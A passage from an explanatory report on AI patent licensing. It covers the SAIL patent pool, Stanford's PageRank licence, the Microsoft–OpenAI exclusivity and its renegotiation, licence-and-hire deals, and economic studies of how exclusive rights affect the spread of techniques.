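| It leaves voluntarily after paying fees for at least three years | It keeps the licence for patents whose priority date (usually the first filing date) is before it left |
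| It leaves sooner, or stops paying | It loses the licence |
| A non-member company takes it over and does not join within six months | It loses the licence, although takeovers by financial investors are exempt |
| It sues another member over the shared technology, attacks that member's patents, or helps an outsider do either | The other member can suspend the licence after 30 days' notice, unless the dispute has ended |
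| It lands on a US restricted-party list, and keeping the licence would break export law | It loses the licence immediately, for as long as both conditions last |

These terms partly fix the problem that deterrence has with assertion entities. If IBM goes bankrupt and an assertion entity buys its patents, the entity still can't use the licensed ones to stop SAIL's members from building foundation models. But SAIL gives no protection against patents that its members never owned, and it doesn't pay for anyone's legal defence. It also wouldn't have covered Singular's suit against Google, partly because the suit concerned chips.

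### Whether it opens the field

SAIL benefits start-ups that join, because a company with no patents gets the same licence as IBM, which contributes most of the qualifying patents. The start-up no longer needs a large portfolio to deter other members from suing, since they have already licensed their qualifying patents to it. A takeover by an outsider could end that licence, which might make other SAIL members more attractive as buyers.

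SAIL's members may license their patents to non-members but don't have to. Marks & Clerk compares SAIL to the market for patents on mobile phone standards, where owners commonly promise to license everyone on fair terms. SAIL's members make no such promise. They also agree not to treat the royalty-free rate as relevant in outside disputes over royalties or injunctions. Mondaq regards the effect of this term on non-members as untested, so a non-member could still try to use the free licences as evidence, since existing licences can weaken a case for an injunction.

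SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network, which protects Linux and other open-source software from patent suits and is much easier to join. The network reports more than 4,000 members, including Google, Amazon and Alibaba, and is free for small businesses and individuals (Open Invention Network, 2026).

OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when it launched, and the two companies that joined later were Canon and Fujitsu. Alphabet's absence matters most, because SAIL's members get no licence to the transformer patents through the group and still depend on Google choosing not to enforce them. Chinese developers are also missing. Linda Biel, who helps to run SAIL, told Scherer that the group had not ruled them out but did not want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. Companies on US restricted-party lists cannot join.

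SAIL lowers the patent barrier for anyone who can join and pay, but does not change it for anyone else. It would favour its members much more if they began suing non-members.

### What the pool does for safety

Calvin and Leung thought a patent pool could do more than prevent lawsuits. Developers could agree on ethical standards, license the pool's patents only to companies that met them, and expel members that did not. They could, for instance, refuse licenses to makers of autonomous weapons. Antitrust law limits competitors' ability to jointly refuse to deal with someone, but Calvin and Leung thought a carefully designed pool could work.

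The SAIL agreement, by contrast, allows a membership to be ended or a licence suspended only for a change of control, withdrawal, non-payment, a breach of certain warranties, or under the litigation and export rules in the table. Unsafe deployment is not among these grounds, and the agreement makes termination on any other ground void. If a member released a dangerous model, the others would apparently have to keep licensing their patents to that member.

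SAIL helps protective techniques spread among its members. Legal 500 notes that the supporting software explicitly includes safety mechanisms, capability controls and oversight tools. If Microsoft patented a better way to monitor agents, Anthropic and Meta could use it without paying or asking, and so could a member with weak safety commitments. Each would still need to know how to make it work.

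The university could lose control of its method through SAIL without joining. If it grants an exclusive licence to a SAIL member without keeping the right to approve sublicences, its patent on the method is arguably one that the member has "the right to license", and the agreement could give every other member a free licence to it. That might be good for safety, since more developers would use the method, but the exclusive licensee would have paid for an advantage it had already promised to share.

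## Exclusive licences in practice, from PageRank to OpenAI and Microsoft

Like the university in the example, Stanford University had to choose a licensee in the 1990s, when two of its doctoral students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, invented PageRank, a method of ranking web pages by the links between them. In its basic form, each page splits its score evenly among the pages it links to, so a link is worth more if it comes from a prominent page with few links. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

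Ku (2002), who directed Stanford's licensing office, explains in *Software Licensing in the University Environment* that Stanford owned PageRank because a government contract had paid two students, Page and Brin, for the research. Ku writes that the university marketed the technology extensively to existing companies before giving an exclusive licence to the students' start-up, Google. Google was willing to spend heavily on development, and Stanford often offered exclusivity when software needed more work before many people could use it.

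Start-ups don't always need exclusivity, though. Stanford gave non-exclusive licences to the chip company MIPS and the networking company Granite Systems, and Ku says that neither company needed an exclusive licence to raise capital or develop products.

### Google's rights over PageRank

Stanford and Google's original licence agreement dates from December 1998. Their *Amended & Restated License Agreement*, which replaced it in October 2003, gave Google exclusive rights to the main PageRank patent until 4 September 2011, ten years after the patent issued. After that, Stanford could license the patent to Google's competitors. Google's annual report for 2009, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google PageRank Becoming Non Exclusive, At Least The Original Patent Document* (2010), says the 2003 agreement extended the exclusive period. The report also says the patent would expire in 2017, which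 is about six years after Google's exclusive rights ended.

The exclusivity was also limited to internet search. The contract defines "exclusive" as a promise by Stanford not to grant further licences in that field, so Stanford could still have licensed PageRank for other uses, such as ranking scientific papers in a private database. Stanford also kept the right to use the method in its own research, including research that other companies sponsored, and to publish what it knew. Google got only a non-exclusive licence to the unpatented ideas and technical data.

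Stanford had some protection if Google did too little with the method. It could make the licence non-exclusive if Google failed to attract more than 50 million unique visitors and 25 billion searches a year. If Google would not serve some market and another company wanted to, Stanford could require Google to negotiate a sublicence in good faith. Stanford also had the first right to sue infringers, and Google could sue alone only if Stanford chose not to.

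Google's 1998 contract with Stanford also included an option on certain later inventions by Page and Brin at the university, which Google used to obtain a second exclusive licence in 2001, according to Stanford and Google's *Google and Stanford License Agreement*. Google owned every improvement it made itself. Stanford received yearly royalties and nearly 2 million Google shares (Science|Business' *A licence to print money*), which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars after Google went public.

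By the time exclusivity ended, the patent probably didn't matter much to competitors. Search Engine Roundtable noted in 2010 that Google's ranking algorithm had changed completely since the original. A rival could ask Stanford for a licence to the 1998 method, but it wouldn't include the improvements Google had made over more than a decade or its records of searches and clicks. Google stayed dominant after its exclusive rights ended, so those rights can't explain its continued dominance. They may have mattered more at the start, when Google had few other advantages and a larger company might otherwise have licensed the same method.

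A recent university licence of an AI method would be a closer comparison, but universities seldom publish the terms, whereas Google's contract is public because Google filed it with the US securities regulator. One possible example is Liquid AI, which four researchers spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build models based on "liquid" neural networks, which can keep adapting as new data arrives. If Liquid AI has a licence from MIT, the terms do not appear to be public.

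The MIT Technology Licensing Office lists an invention by Liquid AI's four founders and a colleague as available for licensing (*Sparse Closed-form Liquid Neural Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Edge Robots*). If the listing is current, MIT has not given the company exclusive rights to that invention in every field. MIT also may not control all of the underlying technology, since researchers at the Vienna University of Technology invented liquid networks before MIT refined them (McKay, *MIT Spinoff Plans to Build New Generation of AI Models*).

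### An "exclusive" licence that the owner could ignore

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed its language model GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and said that customers could keep using GPT-3 through its API, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) also reported. The agreement was closer to a sole licence, because OpenAI kept the right to use and sell the model.

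OpenAI could already keep the model closed by offering it only through its API. With the exclusive licence, OpenAI also promised Microsoft that it would not offer Google or Amazon the same deal.

Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Quartz. Later agreements covered OpenAI's models in general and gave Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, exclusive rights over the API. A cloud service rents out computers and software over the internet, and many businesses prefer to buy AI models through the one that already holds their data.

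| From | Who could use the models | Who could sell access | Whom the terms excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020, GPT-3 only | OpenAI and Microsoft directly; customers through the API | OpenAI, using Azure; Microsoft, in its own products | Other companies that wanted a licence to the model itself |
| 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft directly; customers through the API or finished products | OpenAI and Microsoft, with the API only on Azure | Rival cloud providers, and companies that wanted their own copy |
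| October 2025 | As before, plus anyone running the models whose weights OpenAI released | As before, but other clouds could carry some products and serve US national-security customers | Rival cloud providers, for most API sales |
| April 2026 | As before | OpenAI through any cloud provider; Microsoft | Anyone whom OpenAI chooses not to supply |

Exclusivity restricted who could sell OpenAI's models much more than who could use them. A bank that kept its data with Amazon could still use GPT-4, but it had to buy access from OpenAI or Microsoft and send its requests to Azure. This inconvenience affected where companies bought cloud services. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* credits the arrangement with drawing large businesses to Azure in 2023 and 2024.

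The arrangement also hurt OpenAI. In April 2026 its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are" (quoted in Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*). An owner that grants exclusive distribution can lose customers to competitors that sell everywhere. Microsoft's exclusive rights never covered the whole market, because OpenAI's competitors sold their own models.

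### Rights that would end with AGI

Most licences end on a set date, but for years Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was supposed to end when OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In principle, this let the non-profit that governed OpenAI withhold the company's most powerful systems from its largest commercial partner.

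Under the clause, if OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to new models and OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue (Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*). OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is vague enough that a dispute could have lasted years.

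The companies changed the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and Microsoft took about 27 per cent of it. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights would also no longer all end together:

| Microsoft's right under the October 2025 terms | When it would end |
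|---|---|
| Exclusivity over OpenAI's intellectual property, and of the API on Azure | When OpenAI reached AGI |
| Access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030, whichever came first |
| Use of models and products | After 2032, whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI |

The terms separated the right to use OpenAI's models from the right to learn how they were developed. The research rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, and models meant only for internal use or research. They did not cover architectures, weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models, which Microsoft could keep using after its research rights ended. In 2031, Microsoft could still have sold and adapted OpenAI's latest products, but it would have had no right to learn how OpenAI trained them. It would also have kept its rights to models built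 after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the announcement didn't describe.

The 2025 terms also restricted Microsoft. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they would have constrained only a very ambitious project. Microsoft also announced that it could "now" pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that earlier terms had prevented this. An exclusive licence can therefore stop the licensee from competing with the owner, as well as keep a technique from the owner's existing competitors.

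### How a deal with Amazon ended the exclusivity

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents. The two companies would also build a "stateful runtime environment" for agents. Microsoft still had exclusive rights over OpenAI's API when OpenAI promised Amazon this exclusive right to distribute Frontier.

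The two promises could coexist only if they covered different things, and OpenAI relied on the difference between stateless and stateful services. A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so a customer's program has to resend the whole conversation each time. A stateful service stores the context and earlier work, which suits an agent that works for hours and has to resume after an interruption. On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure's exclusivity applied to stateless APIs. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* notes that the distinction had a legal purpose as well as a technical one, because a runtime environment fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right.

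This resembles designing around a patent, with a contract term in place of the patent claim. But a stateful environment still has to call a model for each step of the agent's reasoning. According to the joint statement, any stateless calls arising from Amazon's collaboration would run on Azure, and Azure would continue to host Frontier even though Amazon would distribute it. The companies could easily disagree about how much of an agent's work Amazon was allowed to handle.

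In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through Amazon without breaking a requirement that customers reach its models through Azure. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, then personally renegotiated their companies' agreement, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

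The amendment of 27 April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and new products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. But OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amazon expected to offer the models within weeks.

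The AGI clause is gone as well. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz reports that a source told CNBC the share is 20 per cent. Microsoft's rights therefore depend only on dates, so if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that everyone agrees is AGI and sells it as a product, Microsoft will have a licence to it.

The amendment mainly moved control over distribution from Microsoft back to OpenAI. The non-exclusive licence allows OpenAI to license its models to other companies but doesn't require it to. OpenAI still decides who gets access and whether anyone outside the company sees the weights.

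Microsoft's income from the partnership kept growing. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of its revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 per cent of the total, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole of the previous financial year (Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026)). Microsoft made less than that from Xbox in the quarter (Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026)). It didn't say how much of the OpenAI revenue came from the revenue share and how much from cloud services, and it might have earned even more with exclusivity. But OpenAI had promised in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft still owned about 24 per cent of the company, so a licensee can depend on its partner's success and have influence over it without any exclusive right.

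### When a non-exclusive licence comes with the staff

Microsoft's licence may also have affected Windsurf, a maker of AI tools for programmers that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025 for about $3 billion. The purchase collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have extended to Windsurf's. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and some of the researchers. Within days the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company.

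Google's arrangement was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up. Several large technology companies have made such deals since 2024. The sums below come from press reports, since the companies mostly did not disclose them.

| Deal | Reported sum | Who moved | What remained of the start-up | Action by regulators |
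|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff | A smaller company that sells AI to businesses | The UK authority reviewed the deal and cleared it |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and part of the research team | The chatbot service, which planned to rely more on other developers' models | The US Justice Department reportedly looked into it in 2025 |
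| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, a co-founder and some researchers | The product, the brand and most of the staff, which Cognition bought | No separate inquiry announced |
| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and others | An independent company that still sells cloud computing | The US Justice Department was investigating in September 2026 |

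All four licences were non-exclusive, so other companies could in theory have licensed the same technology, but a second licensee would get much less than the first. When Google licensed Character.AI's technology, it also hired Shazeer, one of the inventors named on Google's transformer patents, who could explain why the models worked and improve them. A later licensee would get the code and weights but little of the know-how. Improvements Shazeer made at Google would belong to Google, so Character.AI's version would gradually fall behind.

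The start-up may also stop competing. Character.AI had been training its own large models, but after the deal it planned to make more use of other companies' models. The people most likely to build a better model had left, so the licence didn't need a term forbidding the company from building one.

Large companies could try to hire the same people without taking a licence. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. But the old employer might sue if the recruits used its trade secrets. A non-exclusive licence removes most of that risk. The deal with Inflection reportedly included about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

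Another advantage for the buyer is that deals structured this way often avoid the automatic government review that comes with an ordinary merger, as The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* explains. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset under US merger rules, so calling the licence "non-exclusive" may help keep a deal out of review.

Groq's deal with Nvidia is the largest of the four. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model, and Nvidia dominates the AI chip market. Groq announced that it would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and that its cloud service would continue. CNBC put the price at $20 billion. TechCentral.ie's *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, which follows a New York Times report, gives $17 billion.

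Either sum is more than twice Groq's last valuation of roughly $7 billion. That is strangely high for a licence that leaves competitors free to license the same technology. Nvidia was probably paying largely for Groq's engineers, or to make Groq less of a threat.

The Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement, according to two people who spoke anonymously. It is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. The two people said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and that it might find nothing wrong. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called such deals "de facto mergers", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other US competition agency, began looking at them in January 2026. Nvidia says the deal shows that American law encourages start-ups and rewards inventors.

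Groq is doing better than the senators' description suggests. It still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced it was raising $350 million. But Nvidia planned to take part in that round, which would give it a financial interest in the company whose founder and technology it had already obtained.

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had taken on the start-up's team and licensed its technology, even though it had bought no shares. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and was not an especially strong competitor. The decision means that a company can't avoid UK merger control just by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying its shares.

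### Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

The CMA also spent more than a year considering whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger. UK law recognises three levels of control. A company has "material influence" if it can affect another company's policy, "de facto control" if it can in practice determine that policy, and a "controlling interest" if it owns more than half the voting rights. A move from one level to the next can trigger a review.

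In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control, so it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The CMA said that this finding about jurisdiction should not be read as clearing the partnership of competition concerns. The finding suggests, however, that an exclusive licence, billions of dollars of investment and most of a company's computing supply can fall short of control in the legal sense.

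An FTC staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had obtained large financial stakes in the developers and, to varying degrees, exclusivity and rights to be consulted on or control some decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could also see technical and business information unavailable to other companies.

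The report warned, without accusing anyone of breaking the law, that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and more expensive for the developers involved to change cloud provider. These concerns mostly do not depend on an exclusive licence. If Microsoft has detailed knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models, it has an advantage over Amazon whether or not its licence is exclusive.

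The clearest test of Microsoft's power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and had invested billions of dollars, but the decision surprised Nadella, and he had no vote to stop it. He offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, where they could have kept working with technology that Microsoft already had a right to use. The board reinstated Altman within five days.

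## How exclusivity changes the speed of diffusion

An exclusive licence gives its holder little power if competitors have the same technique a few months later. How soon they get it depends on how the owner protects the technique and on how hard it is to reinvent, copy or replace. Exclusivity can also affect whether anyone finishes developing the technique.

### Why exclusivity can slow a technique or speed it up

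The main argument against an exclusive licence for the university's method is that it stops every other developer from using it. The argument for it is that a developer has little reason to pay for the large training run the method still needs if competitors can copy the result for free. A patent also requires the inventor to publish the method, which a company might otherwise keep secret.

Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, according to the literature review in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015). Kitch argued in 1977 that a single patent owner can coordinate later research and prevent wasteful races. Green and Scotchmer showed in 1995 that a patent won't block worthwhile follow-on work if the two sides bargain efficiently, because both can profit from a deal. On that view, patents slow research only when bargaining fails, for example because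 the owner misjudges how much a licensee can pay.

Galasso and Schankerman combine these effects in a small model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose two developers could each turn the university's method into a product for $6 million. The product is worth either $10 million or $8 million, and the developers know which, but the university doesn't. Only one can win the market. If both invest, each has an even chance of winning and loses money on average.

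Without a patent, each developer hesitates to invest because the other might invest too. In the model's solution, each invests with probability 2(*v* − *c*)/*v*, where *v* is the product's value and *c* is the cost. That probability is 80 per cent for the $10 million product, which gives a 96 per cent chance that at least one developer invests. For the $8 million product, the figures are 50 and 75 per cent.

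With a patent, the university offers one developer an exclusive licence for a fixed fee. The developer will pay $2 million whatever the product is worth, but it will pay $4 million only if the product is worth $10 million. The university picks the fee that earns it more on average.

| University's estimate of the chance that the product is worth $10 million | Fee it charges | Chance of development with the exclusive licence | Chance of development without a patent |
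|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | $2 million | 100 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 60 per cent | $4 million | 60 per cent | 88 per cent |

At 40 per cent, exclusivity helps because the licensee no longer fears that a competitor will duplicate its work. At 60 per cent, the university takes the risk of asking for a high fee, which sometimes drives away the only developer it has approached. A royalty on sales would reduce this problem, since the university wouldn't have to guess the product's value in advance.

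### How long competitors have to wait

Suppose the method is finished and the developer using it keeps it secret. Five rivals are trying to reinvent it, and each succeeds at a rate of 0.4 per year, so a rival working alone would take two and a half years on average. If the rivals work independently, the average wait until one succeeds is 1/(5 × 0.4) years, or six months. There is a 14 per cent chance that none has succeeded after a year.

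If the successful rival publishes the method, everyone has it after about six months. If every rival instead keeps its own discovery secret, the last of the five gets the method after an average of 5.7 years.

The calculation also assumes that each rival succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice they may all lack the same thing, such as enough computing power or a particular dataset. Adding more rivals would then shorten the wait by less than calculated.

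An enforced patent blocks rivals even if they reinvent the method. They have to wait until the patent expires, the owner grants them a licence, or they find an alternative the patent doesn't cover.

| How the owner protects the technique | What ends the wait | Average wait in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The first reinvention | Six months |
| Enforced patent, if each rival finds a design-around at a rate of 0.1 per year | The first design-around | Two years |
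| Enforced patent with no possible design-around | Expiry or a licence | Up to 20 years from filing |

Patent disclosure can speed the spread of a technique that is hard to reinvent, but in a crowded field it often comes too late because most applications stay secret for 18 months. The chance that nobody has reinvented the method by then is 55 per cent with one rival but only 5 per cent with five, so the published application is much more likely to contain something new to others when there is only one rival.

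All of these waits start when somebody finishes the technique. If an exclusive licence leads a developer to finish it three years earlier than anyone otherwise would, a six-month wait afterwards is a small drawback. A twenty-year wait would be a large drawback for competitors, although customers could still buy the licensee's product during that time.

### What happened when exclusive rights ended

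The rates in this example are made up, and nobody has measured them for AI. Economists have studied how exclusive rights affected later research in other fields, mostly by comparing technologies under exclusive rights with similar ones that were free to use. None of the main studies isolates the effect of an exclusive licence, so they are indirect evidence about the university's choice.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project posted its data online within a day. Its private competitor, Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 that academics could use for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone with a commercial product had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced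 it, which everyone knew would happen by 2003.

Celera's terms covered 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the total. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

That comparison exaggerates the effect because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and she found no sign that it had reached the more promising ones first. Scientists continued to know less about the genes that stayed under Celera's terms for the extra year. Overall, she estimates that the terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

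Such short-lived restrictions had a surprisingly lasting effect, possibly in part because companies mostly seem to have negotiated with Celera after making a discovery, when they had already spent the money and had little bargaining power. Some may have avoided Celera's genes for that reason. The university could reduce this risk by publishing its licence terms before developers start building on its method.

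Celera may still have sped up genetics overall. After it announced its plan, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. Williams measured what happened to Celera's genes after Celera entered the race, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out.

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm than Celera's contracts. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison with other genes would mislead. After correcting for this, they found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or commercial investment. A likely reason for the difference is that a patent makes the gene's sequence public, while Celera made people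 accept its terms before they could see the data.

Galasso and Schankerman studied a wider range of technologies, using 1,357 Federal Circuit decisions on patent validity. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more likely than others to reject patents, which creates a natural experiment. When the court invalidated a patent, citations to it in later patents rose by about 50 per cent over five years. The rise began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new inventors entering the field and not just from publicity about the ruling.

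Most of the patents showed no clear effect. The increase came from large owners' patents, which small firms cited far more often after a court struck them down. Galasso and Schankerman also estimate a 178 per cent rise in citations in computers and communications, but find no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The computer figure is less certain than the average because they calculated it from how complex the field is and how widely its patents are spread among owners. A separate estimate from computer patents alone was higher but very imprecise.

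Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. An inventor may cite a patent without building on it, and improvements that nobody patents don't appear in the data.

### When permission is not enough

During the First World War, the US government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. It then licensed 727 of them to American companies on non-exclusive terms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared the areas of chemistry that these licences covered with other areas, and found that the licences increased American invention by about 20 per cent.

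The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because American companies lacked know-how. In one court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed. The German company BASF had omitted critical information from the patent application for its ammonia process, and American companies took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Moser and Voena also found that the chemical company DuPont benefited about four times as much from its own licences as from other companies' licences, which suggests that it learned a lot by making the products itself.

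Losing their American patents doesn't seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28 per cent increase in invention in Germany. This is evidence against the view that compulsory licences destroy the incentive to invent. But the case was unusual, and inventors who expected governments to routinely take their patents might behave differently.

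The Bell System dominated American telephones and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that other companies' patents cited Bell's 17 per cent more often over the next five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

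Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's patents for free and still have nobody to sell to. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

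### Which of these cases resemble AI

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Most patents in the court study had no clear effect on later research, which fits the finding that gene patents had little effect on average. The large effects appeared when a small company needed something that a large one controlled, or when people had to accept a contract before they could see the data. Removing a patent helped only companies that already had, or could develop, whatever else they needed.

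| Study | Closest parallel in AI | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | A developer that shares a model on terms that restrict commercial use | Everyone knew that Celera's genes would be free by 2003 |
| Sampat and Williams | A patent that reveals a method many researchers want to use | A gene has no substitute, while many AI techniques do |
| Galasso and Schankerman | A start-up that needs a large company's software patent | All of these patents reached an appeals court, and AI owners have seldom sued |
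| Moser and Voena | A developer that has permission to use a method but lacks the know-how | Chemical companies had to build factories |
| Watzinger and colleagues | A developer that depends on a competitor's cloud service to reach customers | Bell had a near-monopoly, while several companies sell leading AI models |

The Bell and wartime chemistry cases are probably the most useful for understanding AI, because they separate legal permission from computing power, customers and know-how. If a court cancelled every patent on AI training, a small developer would still need thousands of chips and people who know how to run them. The court study is closest in subject, but its results apply to AI only if owners start enforcing their patents.

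### A software patent that owners did enforce

RSA encryption is a better-documented example from software. It gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which the user needs to decrypt it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely without first exchanging a password. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA at MIT in 1977. MIT received a US patent in 1983 and gave an exclusive licence to the inventors' company, RSA Data Security.

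Although RSA Data Security held an exclusive licence to the RSA encryption method, it sold sublicences and software to companies such as Microsoft, Lotus and Netscape, and by the mid-1990s ordinary web browsers used RSA to protect credit card numbers. An exclusive licensee has a reason to spread a technique if it makes money from sublicences, but may prefer to keep the technique to itself if it sells a competing product.

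The RSA patent was more of an obstacle for programmers who gave their software away. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991 without a patent licence, which led to a long dispute with the company that controlled the patent. GnuPG, a later free program, initially used other methods instead of RSA. Implementers also avoided OCB, a later patented encryption method. Programmers outside the United States could use RSA freely because its inventors had published it before applying for a patent, which ruled out patents in most other countries.

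RSA also shows how a patent can keep a method exclusive for longer than secrecy can. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found an equivalent method in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but outsiders reinvented it after about four years. The US patent gave MIT and its licensee exclusive rights for about 17 years. The licensee released the method to the public in September 2000, two weeks before the patent expired.

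It is hard to say how much faster encryption would have spread without the patent, because the US government restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the same period, which also discouraged companies from building it into their products. Programmers could use alternatives to RSA, but they lost compatibility with software that used it.

### How quickly others rebuilt AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a more recent example. Its owner published the method but reserved its commercial use. The system predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, which makes it useful for designing drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but did not release the code. Isomorphic could use it to develop drugs, but other scientists could use it only for non-commercial work, through a free website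 that limited how many predictions they could make and which drug-like molecules they could test.

Many scientists objected that they couldn't check or build on the results. DeepMind released the code that November and offered the weights to academics on request, but still barred commercial use. By then a drug company could get a comparable system elsewhere.

| Release | System and developer | Commercial use | Performance |
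|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | Allowed through a website at first, and later with the model itself | Correctly placed 77 per cent of drug-like molecules in a standard test, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3, according to its developer |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT | Allowed, with the weights and training code | Similar to AlphaFold 3 in its developers' tests |
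| June 2025 | Boltz-2, from MIT and the drug company Recursion | Allowed | Also estimates how strongly a molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't |
| October 2025 | A preview of OpenFold3, from an academic and industry consortium | Allowed | Had not yet matched AlphaFold 3 for every kind of molecule |

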